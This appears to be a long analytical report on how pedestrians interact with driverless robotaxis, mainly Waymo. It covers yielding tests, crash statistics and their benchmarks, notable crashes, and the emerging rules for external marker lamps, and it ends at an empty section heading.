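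Some people confront driverless cars out of annoyance rather than in play. The Christian Science Monitor's *Road report* describes a shopper at a Costco in Arizona who paced around a Waymo that was blocking his parking space and knocked on its windows, although nobody was inside. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) mentions drunk pedestrians who kicked, defaced or pushed over robots in shopping malls. A slow, waist-high robot is a much easier target than a two-tonne car, so those incidents are weak evidence of how many people would attack a robotaxi.

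These stories show that people exploit or harass automated vehicles, but they don't show how common this is or whether people do it less once the cars are familiar.

### Three stops in ten at a San Francisco crosswalk

In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, reported that Waymos often failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would step off the kerb, then stop and look at the approaching car. Slashdot quotes him as reporting that the Waymo stopped about three times in ten, over more than 20 attempts.

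Fowler could not work out why the cars stopped for him at some times and not others. He tried crossing in heavy and light traffic, crossing with a second person and sticking out one foot, and each worked only sometimes. Darting into the street did make the cars stop. Fowler filmed more than a dozen cars driving past him in a single week, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). None of the cars hit him, but according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, some drove past while he was standing on a small median halfway across.

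Waymo replied that its cars check for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and account for the speed and distance of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars next to it aren't yielding. The company did not admit breaking any law but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement". Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with him.

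If forward motion is an important cue, Fowler's caution may have worked against him. A pedestrian who takes one step and then waits to see whether the car will yield no longer gives that cue as clearly as someone who strides out without checking. Cars that respond this way encourage people to stride out, and those who learn to do so will eventually try it in front of a car that is too close to stop.

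Waymo's point about adjacent cars has merit. On a road with several lanes, a car that stops can hide the pedestrian from a driver in the next lane, as the stopped trucks did in Ye and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment. Koopman responds that a Waymo should stop conspicuously anyway to encourage other drivers to stop too. That might work where drivers are attentive, but it makes the pedestrian depend on drivers who have just been ignoring the crosswalk.

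Human drivers are not clearly better at yielding. Pixel Envy notes that many of them also drove through Fowler's crosswalk, on a road with a 35 mph limit. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), which analyses driver behaviour at intersections without signals, reports yielding rates of 51% for groups of more than two pedestrians, about 54% for people with strollers or small children, and between 17% and 25% for people with bicycles or scooters. Fowler made only about 20 attempts, so his result of three in ten is compatible with a true yielding rate anywhere from about 12% to 54% and cannot show that Waymos yield less often than people do.

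The accounts of the test also do not give the cars' distance when he stepped out. A car at 35 mph needs about 41 metres to stop at a moderate braking rate of 3 m/s², and without braking it covers that distance in 2.6 seconds. Some of the Waymos may therefore have been too close to stop comfortably. This is unlikely to explain all of the failures, since he deliberately gave the cars the chance to stop.

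Fowler's friends reported that the cars were too careful on quiet streets and too aggressive around schools. He concluded that people are safer inside an automated vehicle than near one.

### What assertive driving gains and costs

Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. In that situation, the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that made a "California stop", slowing down at an intersection without stopping completely.

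In other respects the cars were still unusually law-abiding. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion piece from about the same time, argues that people notice them mainly because they keep to the speed limit. Cyclists and pedestrians are used to drivers who exceed it by 5 or 10 mph or more. A car can drive slowly and still go first, so a pedestrian cannot tell from its speed how readily it will yield.

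The reason for making cars bolder is that timid ones hold everybody up. Robohub states the trade-off: a more timid car annoys more of the people behind it, and a less timid one is more likely to make a mistake and cause an accident. A simple calculation shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at a crossing at random, λ of them per second on average, and that the car moves only when it has a gap of τ seconds before the next one. Its average wait is

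(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ

| Pedestrians arriving | Average wait for a 5-second gap | Average wait for a 3-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| One every second | 142 seconds | 16 seconds |

A more assertive car saves a second on a quiet street and more than two minutes at a busy crossing. Operators therefore have the most to gain from assertive driving where there are the most pedestrians to frighten or hit. The people in the cars save time, but pedestrians bear the risk. It is also easier for a company to measure the time its cars lose than the number of people who decide not to cross.

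The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggests that Waymo's cars have become more assertive and have also picked up dangerous human driving habits. Austin's largest school district reported at least 19 incidents in which robotaxis did not fully stop for school buses loading or unloading children, which is illegal in every state. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts have also raised concerns about crosswalks, and that Waymo voluntarily recalled its software because of the school bus incidents.

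Assertive driving is a plausible but unproven explanation for driverless cars passing stopped school buses. The software might instead misinterpret the bus's stop arm and flashing lights, and making the car more cautious in general would not correct that.

No single level of boldness suits every situation. The family at the kerb and Fowler both needed a car that responded to what they did, by going when the family waved and stopping when Fowler stepped out.

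### Police officers, fire crews and dead traffic lights

Officials who direct traffic have the same difficulty as the family who waved. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* reports that, according to Austin police, robotaxis failed to follow officers' hand signals and drove around barricades into closed construction zones. An officer keeping traffic away from an accident or a fire has to intervene when this happens, whereas a pedestrian can wait for the car to pass.

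CNN published the broadest collection of such complaints in June 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. The investigation documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, drove into floodwater or obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco residents described close calls between Waymos and cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

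San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Austin city leaders said that Waymo vehicles had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo answered that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

Complaints about stalled cars go back to the first driverless services. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, says that a car that had entered a bike lane would not have done so if a cyclist had been there. That addresses the fear of a collision, but a cyclist who arrives a moment later still has to swerve into traffic to get past.

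In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which Waymos stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service. In Atlanta, the Miami Herald reported, three Waymos blocked one direction of a street at a broken light that was flashing red, while people got out of their cars and filmed them.

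Drivers treat an intersection with a dead or flashing red light as a four-way stop, so the blackout reproduced the problem Brown had filmed, at many corners at once. A stationary Waymo is safer for a pedestrian than a moving one, but the cars swerving round it add another danger, and their drivers may not see who is crossing in front of it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) therefore argues that engineers should stop assuming that a halt is always the safe outcome and should let people on the scene help the vehicle to continue.

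### Clips, complaints and counts

Most of this evidence comes from people who had a reason to record or complain. Companies keep most of their records private, so Brown turned to YouTube. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes 93 videos he had collected earlier. Most showed Tesla's driver-assistance system, and only nine showed Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's.

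Few people watch clips of a car yielding smoothly, so posted videos probably exaggerate how often things go wrong. Enthusiasts may leave out embarrassing rides, which would bias the sample the other way. Fowler tested the crosswalk where he had already had trouble, and his friends had different experiences elsewhere. A longer record of one vehicle avoids some of these problems. Zheng (2026) used such a record in *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* to identify recurring mistakes.

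Waymo's comparison of incidents with rides has the opposite weakness, because it can miss failures that nobody reports. A single ride can include dozens of encounters with pedestrians, and people who wait at the kerb while a Waymo drives past seldom file a report. The dozen failures Fowler encountered in a week might have gone unrecorded if he were not a journalist. Maxwell reports that Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near-misses to regulators, but it did not pass.

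Trajectory studies, which reconstruct the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, should be less selective. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) compares pedestrians' near-collisions with automated and human-driven vehicles. Pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles. When an automated vehicle was moving at more than 3.5 metres per second (about 13 km/h) and the pedestrian at less than 1.9 metres per second, the pedestrian yielded in 73.6% of cases. In the most common encounters, with a fast pedestrian and a slow vehicle, the vehicle yielded in 97.4% of cases.

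The paper attributes the difference to greater caution, perhaps because people find automated vehicles unfamiliar or are unsure how they will respond. This would agree with the Stanford field experiment, in which slightly more people hesitated in front of the hidden-driver car, and it is the opposite of what Millard-Ball expects. However, the encounters came from a machine-learning model that simulates both parties, so they are only as realistic as the model. They also cover only dangerous situations, and most crossings are not dangerous.

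Even with perfect recordings, counting who yielded would not show whether pedestrians were being needlessly cautious or using good judgment. Fowler yielded to about seven in ten Waymos, and he was right to. Researchers would also need to know what the car was about to do when the pedestrian decided, and probably only the company's logs contain that.

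## Crash statistics and individual incidents

Crashes are better documented than failures to yield because companies have to report them. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, at first even when the damage was trivial. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its cars are in crashes that injure pedestrians and compare that rate with human drivers'. These are the best figures a pedestrian has for deciding how much to trust a Waymo, but they don't give the chance that it will stop at a particular crosswalk.

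### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts all crashes involving its driverless cars, regardless of who was at fault. It then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It bases this estimate on police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways.

The company adjusts the crash rate for human drivers in two ways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. It also allows for a federal estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so 68 recorded crashes become 100. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the first usually raises the human crash rate and the second always does.

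By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77.

Part of that reduction comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 31 of 64 driverless Waymos in fairly serious crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated vehicles and human drivers in how often their crashes hurt somebody. Empty cars mostly don't affect the figures for pedestrians, since a pedestrian can get hurt whether or not the car has passengers.

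### The pedestrian and cyclist figures

In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the benchmark over 56.7 million miles. The figure has hardly moved since. For the 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo put the reduction at 93% for pedestrians (76 fewer crashes) and 84% for cyclists (48 fewer). The releases before and after that one give these counts:

| Data to | Million miles | Pedestrian injury crashes, benchmark | Pedestrian injury crashes, Waymo | Cyclist injury crashes, benchmark | Cyclist injury crashes, Waymo |
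|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 66 | 5 (−92%) | 46 | 7 (−85%) |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 93 | 7 (−93%) | 65 | 9 (−86%) |

Seven crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million for the benchmark. The estimates are uncertain because the counts are small. If the benchmark is exactly right, a standard Poisson calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 84% to 97% for the pedestrian reduction and 74% to 94% for the cyclist reduction.

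Each release includes all the miles in the one before, so the steady percentages partly reflect the same data. The miles added after the December release are a fairer check. In those roughly 100 million miles, Waymo's cars had two pedestrian injury crashes, compared with about 27 expected from the benchmark. There is no sign that the more assertive driving of recent software has injured more pedestrians, but two crashes are too few to rule out even a doubling of the earlier rate.

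### What happens with a different benchmark

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even scratches, the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

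The study is much less informative about people outside cars. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. That rate is 76% below the human one, but the interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. Three crashes involved cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with an even wider interval. These intervals are too wide for the results to confirm or contradict Waymo's.

Waymo's human benchmark is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, about four times the 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million in the IIHS data, even though the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the IIHS used whole urban areas, including Oakland and the suburbs around San Francisco, whereas Waymo mostly drove in the city itself, where far more people walk.

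At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have hit about 23 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven crashes would be 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. The comparison still favors Waymo on pedestrians even though it is almost certainly biased against the company, because it compares city driving with suburban driving and leaves out unreported human crashes. For cyclists, the same calculation gives about 14 expected crashes against nine actual ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer cyclists therefore depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark, even if that benchmark is the better one.

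### Reservations about the record

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Quartz reports similar reservations from analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, the worst crashes are too rare to give large counts, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

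Waymo doesn't yet compare its deaths with those involving human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, the expected number over 271 million miles is only about six, and fewer of those would kill a pedestrian.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer. A pedestrian might reasonably want to compare a Waymo with a sober, attentive driver, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

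Operators write their own crash descriptions, which can be incomplete. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the separate coded fields in the same reports. Of 512 crashes where the coded data named a police agency, the model classified 240 as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the operator had not mentioned police involvement. The coded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. The IIHS researchers also used this kind of text to decide which crashes to count, but they did not use a language model. Waymo's injury figures come mainly from the coded fields, so incomplete descriptions affect them less.

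### Other companies

No other US operator publishes enough mileage for a comparable calculation. An early attempt, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), covered about one million driverless miles from Waymo in San Francisco and three-quarters of a million from Cruise, too few to show much about pedestrian injuries.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have. Jang did this for every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human drivers do both equally often. The ratio was similar without Waymo (0.14 instead of 0.12), though with a very wide interval. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share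 of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a company whose cars had every type of crash twice as often would have the same mix, so a pedestrian can't use these results to judge whether a Zoox or a Tesla deserves the trust that a Waymo has earned.

In the IIHS data, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report, two of them involving pedestrians. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's 64. That difference amounts to only a few crashes, too few to rank the companies.

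### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software had detected

According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road at night. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

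When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent needless hard stops. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers.

The car was travelling at about 43 mph when it first detected Herzberg, several seconds before the collision and more than 100 metres away. With the tyre grip and software reaction time assumed in the earlier examples, it could have stopped in about 31 metres. Many pedestrians want to know above all whether an automated vehicle has seen them, but the car in Tempe detected Herzberg and still hit and killed her.

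### San Francisco, 2023: the car that moved again

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

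A good human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact. The car's second movement is harder to excuse, since almost anyone would have stayed still after running over a person. Pulling out of traffic is normally sensible after a minor bump, but the software did so without detecting that somebody was under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise later accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. Its own inquiry blamed poor internet, bad leadership and "flawed" decisions, according to a headline from NBC Bay Area. The company laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

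The whole episode would count as one crash in a table of injury crashes. Cruise lost its permits because of the dragging and the attempt to keep it quiet, but neither would add to the total.

### Santa Monica, 2026: how slow is slow enough

In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 before contact. The company said that, in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the Waymo's quick reaction cut the impact energy by a factor of about five.

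But the model assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed, and NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A car slowing from 17 to 6 mph travels about 5.2 metres after detecting the hazard, while a car starting at 15 mph, with the same grip and reaction time, would stop in 4.6 metres. This rough estimate ignores the child's movement in the meantime, but it suggests that a careful parent driving slightly more slowly past the school might have avoided the collision, if the lower speed made up for reacting later than the software.

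Waymo's supporters can point out that the child went home with minor injuries, while its critics can point out that the car did not adjust its speed for what might be behind a parked vehicle.

### San Francisco, 2026: thirteen feet from a toddler

One morning in late August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Fisher saw a Waymo pull away from a stop sign just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher said he thought his child "could have very easily been killed."

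Waymo disputes this, saying that the car's sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped by the time Fisher put the stroller in its way. Fisher said that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but that he did not wait to see whether it would yield.

Both accounts of the danger could be sincere. A car that has just left a stop sign is moving slowly, and at 10 km/h quick software can stop it in little more than a metre. At 20 km/h it would need about 3.4 metres, less than the 4 metres that were left, so Waymo may well be right that its car would not have hit the girl. But Fisher could not have known that, and he had perhaps a second to decide. It would be odd to call him distrustful for not relying on a display to keep his daughter safe.

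The family and a passenger in the car complained to Waymo. But the car did not touch anyone, so the incident will not appear in the company's injury figures.

### School buses and the recall

Passing a stopped school bus is a clearer failure than the near miss, because the law gives drivers no discretion. After the incidents in Austin and elsewhere, Waymo issued a recall in 2025, which meant updating the cars' software rather than bringing them to a garage. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

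An inquiry doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are at fault, and without knowing how many stopped buses they meet, we can't tell whether they pass them more often than human drivers do. The question matters even if they are no worse than human drivers, because a careless driver endangers the children at one bus, while a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. A good update can also correct the whole fleet, which is why it would be so damaging if this update failed to do so.

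Children getting off a school bus rely on cars to stop, and few are old enough to check that they have. If a Waymo passes the stopped bus and no child steps into the road, the injury rate stays the same. The rate could stay low for years even if the cars kept breaking the rule against passing stopped school buses, which exists for the rare moment when a child does step out.

### Whether crash news changes trust

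Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence, but they don't measure the reduction. Two AAA polls come closest to measuring it. The share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death.

That is a substantial change, but it is weak evidence of the crash's effect on opinion. AAA asked different people each time. A Tesla driver also died five days after Herzberg, in a much-reported crash while the car was steering itself. About three-quarters of drivers had been afraid in early 2017, so the rise only returned opinion to its level of a year earlier. The polls also asked about riding in automated vehicles, whereas BikePGH asked people in Pittsburgh about sharing the road with them. Most said Herzberg's death had not changed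 their minds, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

Vlakveld and colleagues found that cyclists gave way to automated cars more often after watching a negative video, which is better evidence that bad news changes behaviour. It is unclear how long this effect lasts. In the simulator experiments, trust collapsed after a false signal and mostly recovered at the next correct one, but participants saw that correct signal within a minute or so. People who live in a city without robotaxis and read about one dragging a pedestrian don't get to see the technology work properly afterwards.

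To find out whether a crash changes pedestrians' trust and the way they cross, researchers would have to survey and observe the same pedestrians before and after it. Because crashes are unpredictable, the study would already have to be running in a city with robotaxis. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the crash from the effect of the company's response. Cruise's handling of the crash footage, for example, gave people a reason to distrust its statements about safety, and that distrust would be reasonable even if its cars had been very safe.

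### What an injury rate leaves out

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) quotes Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University, who warns that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that ends without a collision. If, for example, Waymo's cars met one pedestrian who wanted to cross in every mile they drove, and frightened one in 10,000 of them, they would frighten about 27,000 people over 271 million miles, none of whom would appear among the seven injury crashes.

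Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes do the same. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and a driver swerves round it into a pedestrian, the comparison doesn't count that injury. Maxwell mentions that three human-driven cars collided in a chain reaction in Denver after an empty Waymo suddenly stopped in the street. The police did not blame the Waymo and cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

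Near misses can also reflect well on a car. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes clips that the company released, including one in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the Waymo stops in time. Because Waymo chose the clips, they show that its cars can avoid such collisions but not how often they do. An independent count of near misses would have to separate those the car caused from those in which it prevented a crash.

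For pedestrians, the most important thing missing from crash statistics is their own behaviour. In the crossing game, the best choice depends on the chance that the car will fail to yield to someone who steps out. An injury rate per mile doesn't measure that chance, because most pedestrians don't step out until they are fairly sure the car will yield. When Fowler waited on the median while a Waymo drove past, he prevented the collision, but the mile is still counted as safe in the car's record. A car that yields three times in ten can have an excellent injury record as long as people keep out of its way.

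If pedestrians come to trust the record and start stepping out sooner, the cars will encounter situations that were much rarer in the first 271 million miles. The injury rate could then rise even if the software does not change.

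## Signals on vehicles in service, the rules for them, and the dispute over their need

Signals on working vehicles show which ideas proved practical, because a display on a robotaxi, unlike one on a simulated car, has to be affordable, survive rain and car washes, and comply with lighting law. They are weaker evidence of which ideas help pedestrians, since a company may keep a cheap, legal light on its cars even if nobody outside looks at it.

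### From 70 designs to a few lights

The count of 70 designs by mid-2019 comes from *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020). Dey and colleagues collected the designs from research papers, patents and company announcements, and classified each by 18 characteristics, including its colour, message and intended road users. All but two designs were visual. Of the 70, 64 addressed pedestrians and 16 addressed cyclists. Forty-five signalled that the vehicle was yielding. Sixteen had a separate signal to show that the vehicle was driving itself, and only three showed this alone.

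Dey and colleagues also compared the designs with vehicle lighting rules that reserve red, amber, yellow, green, white and some blues for other purposes. They judged that 25 designs complied and 25 did not, and most of the rest were unclear. White, the most common colour in the designs, was reserved. Turquoise was one of the few colours that were not, which helps to explain why it later became popular.

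Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether researchers had since agreed on anything. They searched four databases in July 2025, kept 512 publications and added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. Tran coded the topics of all 620 by hand. The team also searched for designs by 47 companies and found seven patents, 31 concepts and 14 systems in use, counting delivery robots as well as cars.

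Researchers studied lights in 163 publications, screens in 153, faces and eyes in 47, sounds in 44 and projections in 37. The signals on concept cars were just as varied. Audi proposed a laser that spelled "Stop!" on the road, and Jaguar built a car with eyes. Tran and colleagues found that working vehicles mostly use light bars, roof displays and basic sounds, and regulators permit even fewer signals. Tran and colleagues call this narrowing a filtering funnel and interpret it as convergence on simple visual signals.

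The variety of signals does narrow from research papers to vehicles in use, but probably less than the funnel suggests. The ten entries for passenger vehicles in use cover only seven companies, because several concern Waymo. Seven companies would show less variety than hundreds of papers even if they chose their signals at random. Two of the seven, Navya and Drive.ai, used text, symbols or emoji.

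Most of the 70 early designs signalled that the car was yielding, whereas the lamp that regulators are now writing into law shows only that the car is driving itself. The lamp's progress through the committees therefore doesn't mean that researchers have found the best way to tell a pedestrian that a car will stop.

Patents are a poor guide to future products, since companies use them to claim as many ideas as they can. One General Motors patent is relevant to the crossing game because it covers a car that responds to people who harass it, first with lights and sounds, then by changing how it drives or notifying the authorities. Camara and Fox proposed mild penalties for the same purpose, but Tran and colleagues list no vehicle in service that imposes any.

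### What vehicles display now

Waymo gave its cars lit roof domes in 2020 so that riders could find the right one. According to Tran and colleagues, by 2023 the domes also showed yellow and green icons to warn that a pedestrian was crossing or someone was getting in or out. Another message told cyclists that a door was about to open, and the cars could address emergency crews through a loudspeaker. In 2025 Waymo added legally required reversing beeps. It also uses a melody to help riders with poor sight find their car.

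Waymo has added more signals to its vehicles in service, but few of them help a pedestrian decide whether to cross. The door warning is perhaps the most useful, because a cyclist cannot tell from a parked car's movement that someone is about to get out. The dome uses yellow and green, which were both on Dey and colleagues' list of reserved colours, so their colour check was only a rough guide to what is possible on a street.

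Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on their vehicles' movement to communicate, while WeRide uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local habits. Tran and colleagues found no public record of displays in wide use in China, but they reviewed only publications in English and warn that information about Chinese fleets is sparse. The automated vehicles in the Guangzhou crossing experiment had marker lamps on their roofs, so some Chinese robotaxis show that they are automated but leave pedestrians to judge from movement whether they will stop.

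Mercedes-Benz put turquoise marker lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets drivers look away from the road but requires them to take over when asked. The company tested the lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The company's paper *ADS Marker Lamps* reports strong interest and positive feedback from customers, but customer feedback is little help in judging how pedestrians respond. The paper also reports benefits for drivers and traffic authorities. For example, a police officer who sees the lamps knows why the driver is looking at a phone.

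### Voluntary standards and national rules

SAE International first issued its recommended practice for marker lamps, J3134, in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (December 2025), covers how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on. Companies follow it voluntarily.

The International Organization for Standardization published guidance on visual signals, ISO/PAS 23735, in 2025. According to BSI's *Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles*, the guidance applies to Level 4 and 5 vehicles that have no manual mode, and assumes that they will look distinctive. That assumption is reasonable for a Zoox, which has no steering wheel, but a Mercedes looks the same whether the software or the driver is in control.

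Singapore is the only country in Tran and colleagues' review with a law in force on signals for automated vehicles. They write in their table that the 2024 rules require distinctive lighting in automated mode, but in their text they write only that the authorities can require signals in trials. China drafted a national standard for marker lamps in 2023. Tran and colleagues still list it as a draft, and Potter wrote in October 2026 that China was studying the idea.

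### The United Nations and American drafts

Many countries base their vehicle rules on UN regulations. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), Japan had wanted rules for marker lamps by then, but the UN's lighting group received a first draft only in October. Japan urged the group to finish quickly, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about using turquoise. The chair asked for an official document for the next session.

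Under the UN draft, an approved installation must include front and rear lamps, and side lamps are optional on most vehicles. Each country may decide whether vehicles must use the lamps, which would come on automatically where they are required and stay off where they are forbidden. GlobalAutoRegs notes that OICA, the international association of carmakers, had earlier objected to leaving this choice to individual countries.

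Even the brightest marker lamp would be dimmer than an ordinary car's daytime running lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the June technical draft sets a front marker lamp's intensity at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, while daytime running lamps have a minimum of 400. That may be enough for a police officer alongside, but a pedestrian who wants to know what sort of car is coming needs to see the lamp from much farther away.

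Several questions were still open in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status Report* mentions a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and uncertainty about whether the lamps might pulse. A September proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) rules out flashing and would switch off the marker lamp on the side where an indicator is in use. That would keep the indicator easy to see for pedestrians, who rely on it to tell whether a car is about to turn across their path.

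In the United States, NHTSA proposed rules for marker lamps in October 2026, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* gives 25 November as the deadline for comments. According to Potter, the lamps would be optional, and a driverless car without them would remain legal. A company that chose to fit them would need one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, at least 15 inches above the ground. The lamps would shine steadily, and only while nobody was expected to watch the road. A test car steered by software would presumably stay unlit while a safety driver was monitoring the software.

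The proposal would also bar companies from adding extra cyan lights along the body. The cyan band that Colley, Kopp and colleagues found useful to pedestrians, cyclists and drivers would not comply, because it pulses and runs round the whole car. Regulators have good reason to give each colour only one meaning. But if they reserve turquoise for a steady marker lamp, designers will need another colour for a light that signals yielding, and most other colours are already in use.

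Older lighting rules leave little room for these signals. American and Canadian standards restrict the colour, position, brightness and activation of lamps, and UN Regulation 149 allows projected symbols only in white. According to UNECE, a UN working group has proposed refusing approval to any lighting device that the installation rules do not mention, except warning lamps and officially exempted new technology. Under that rule, even a useful display would be illegal until a regulation covered it, unless it was exempt.

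### The case for and against marker lamps

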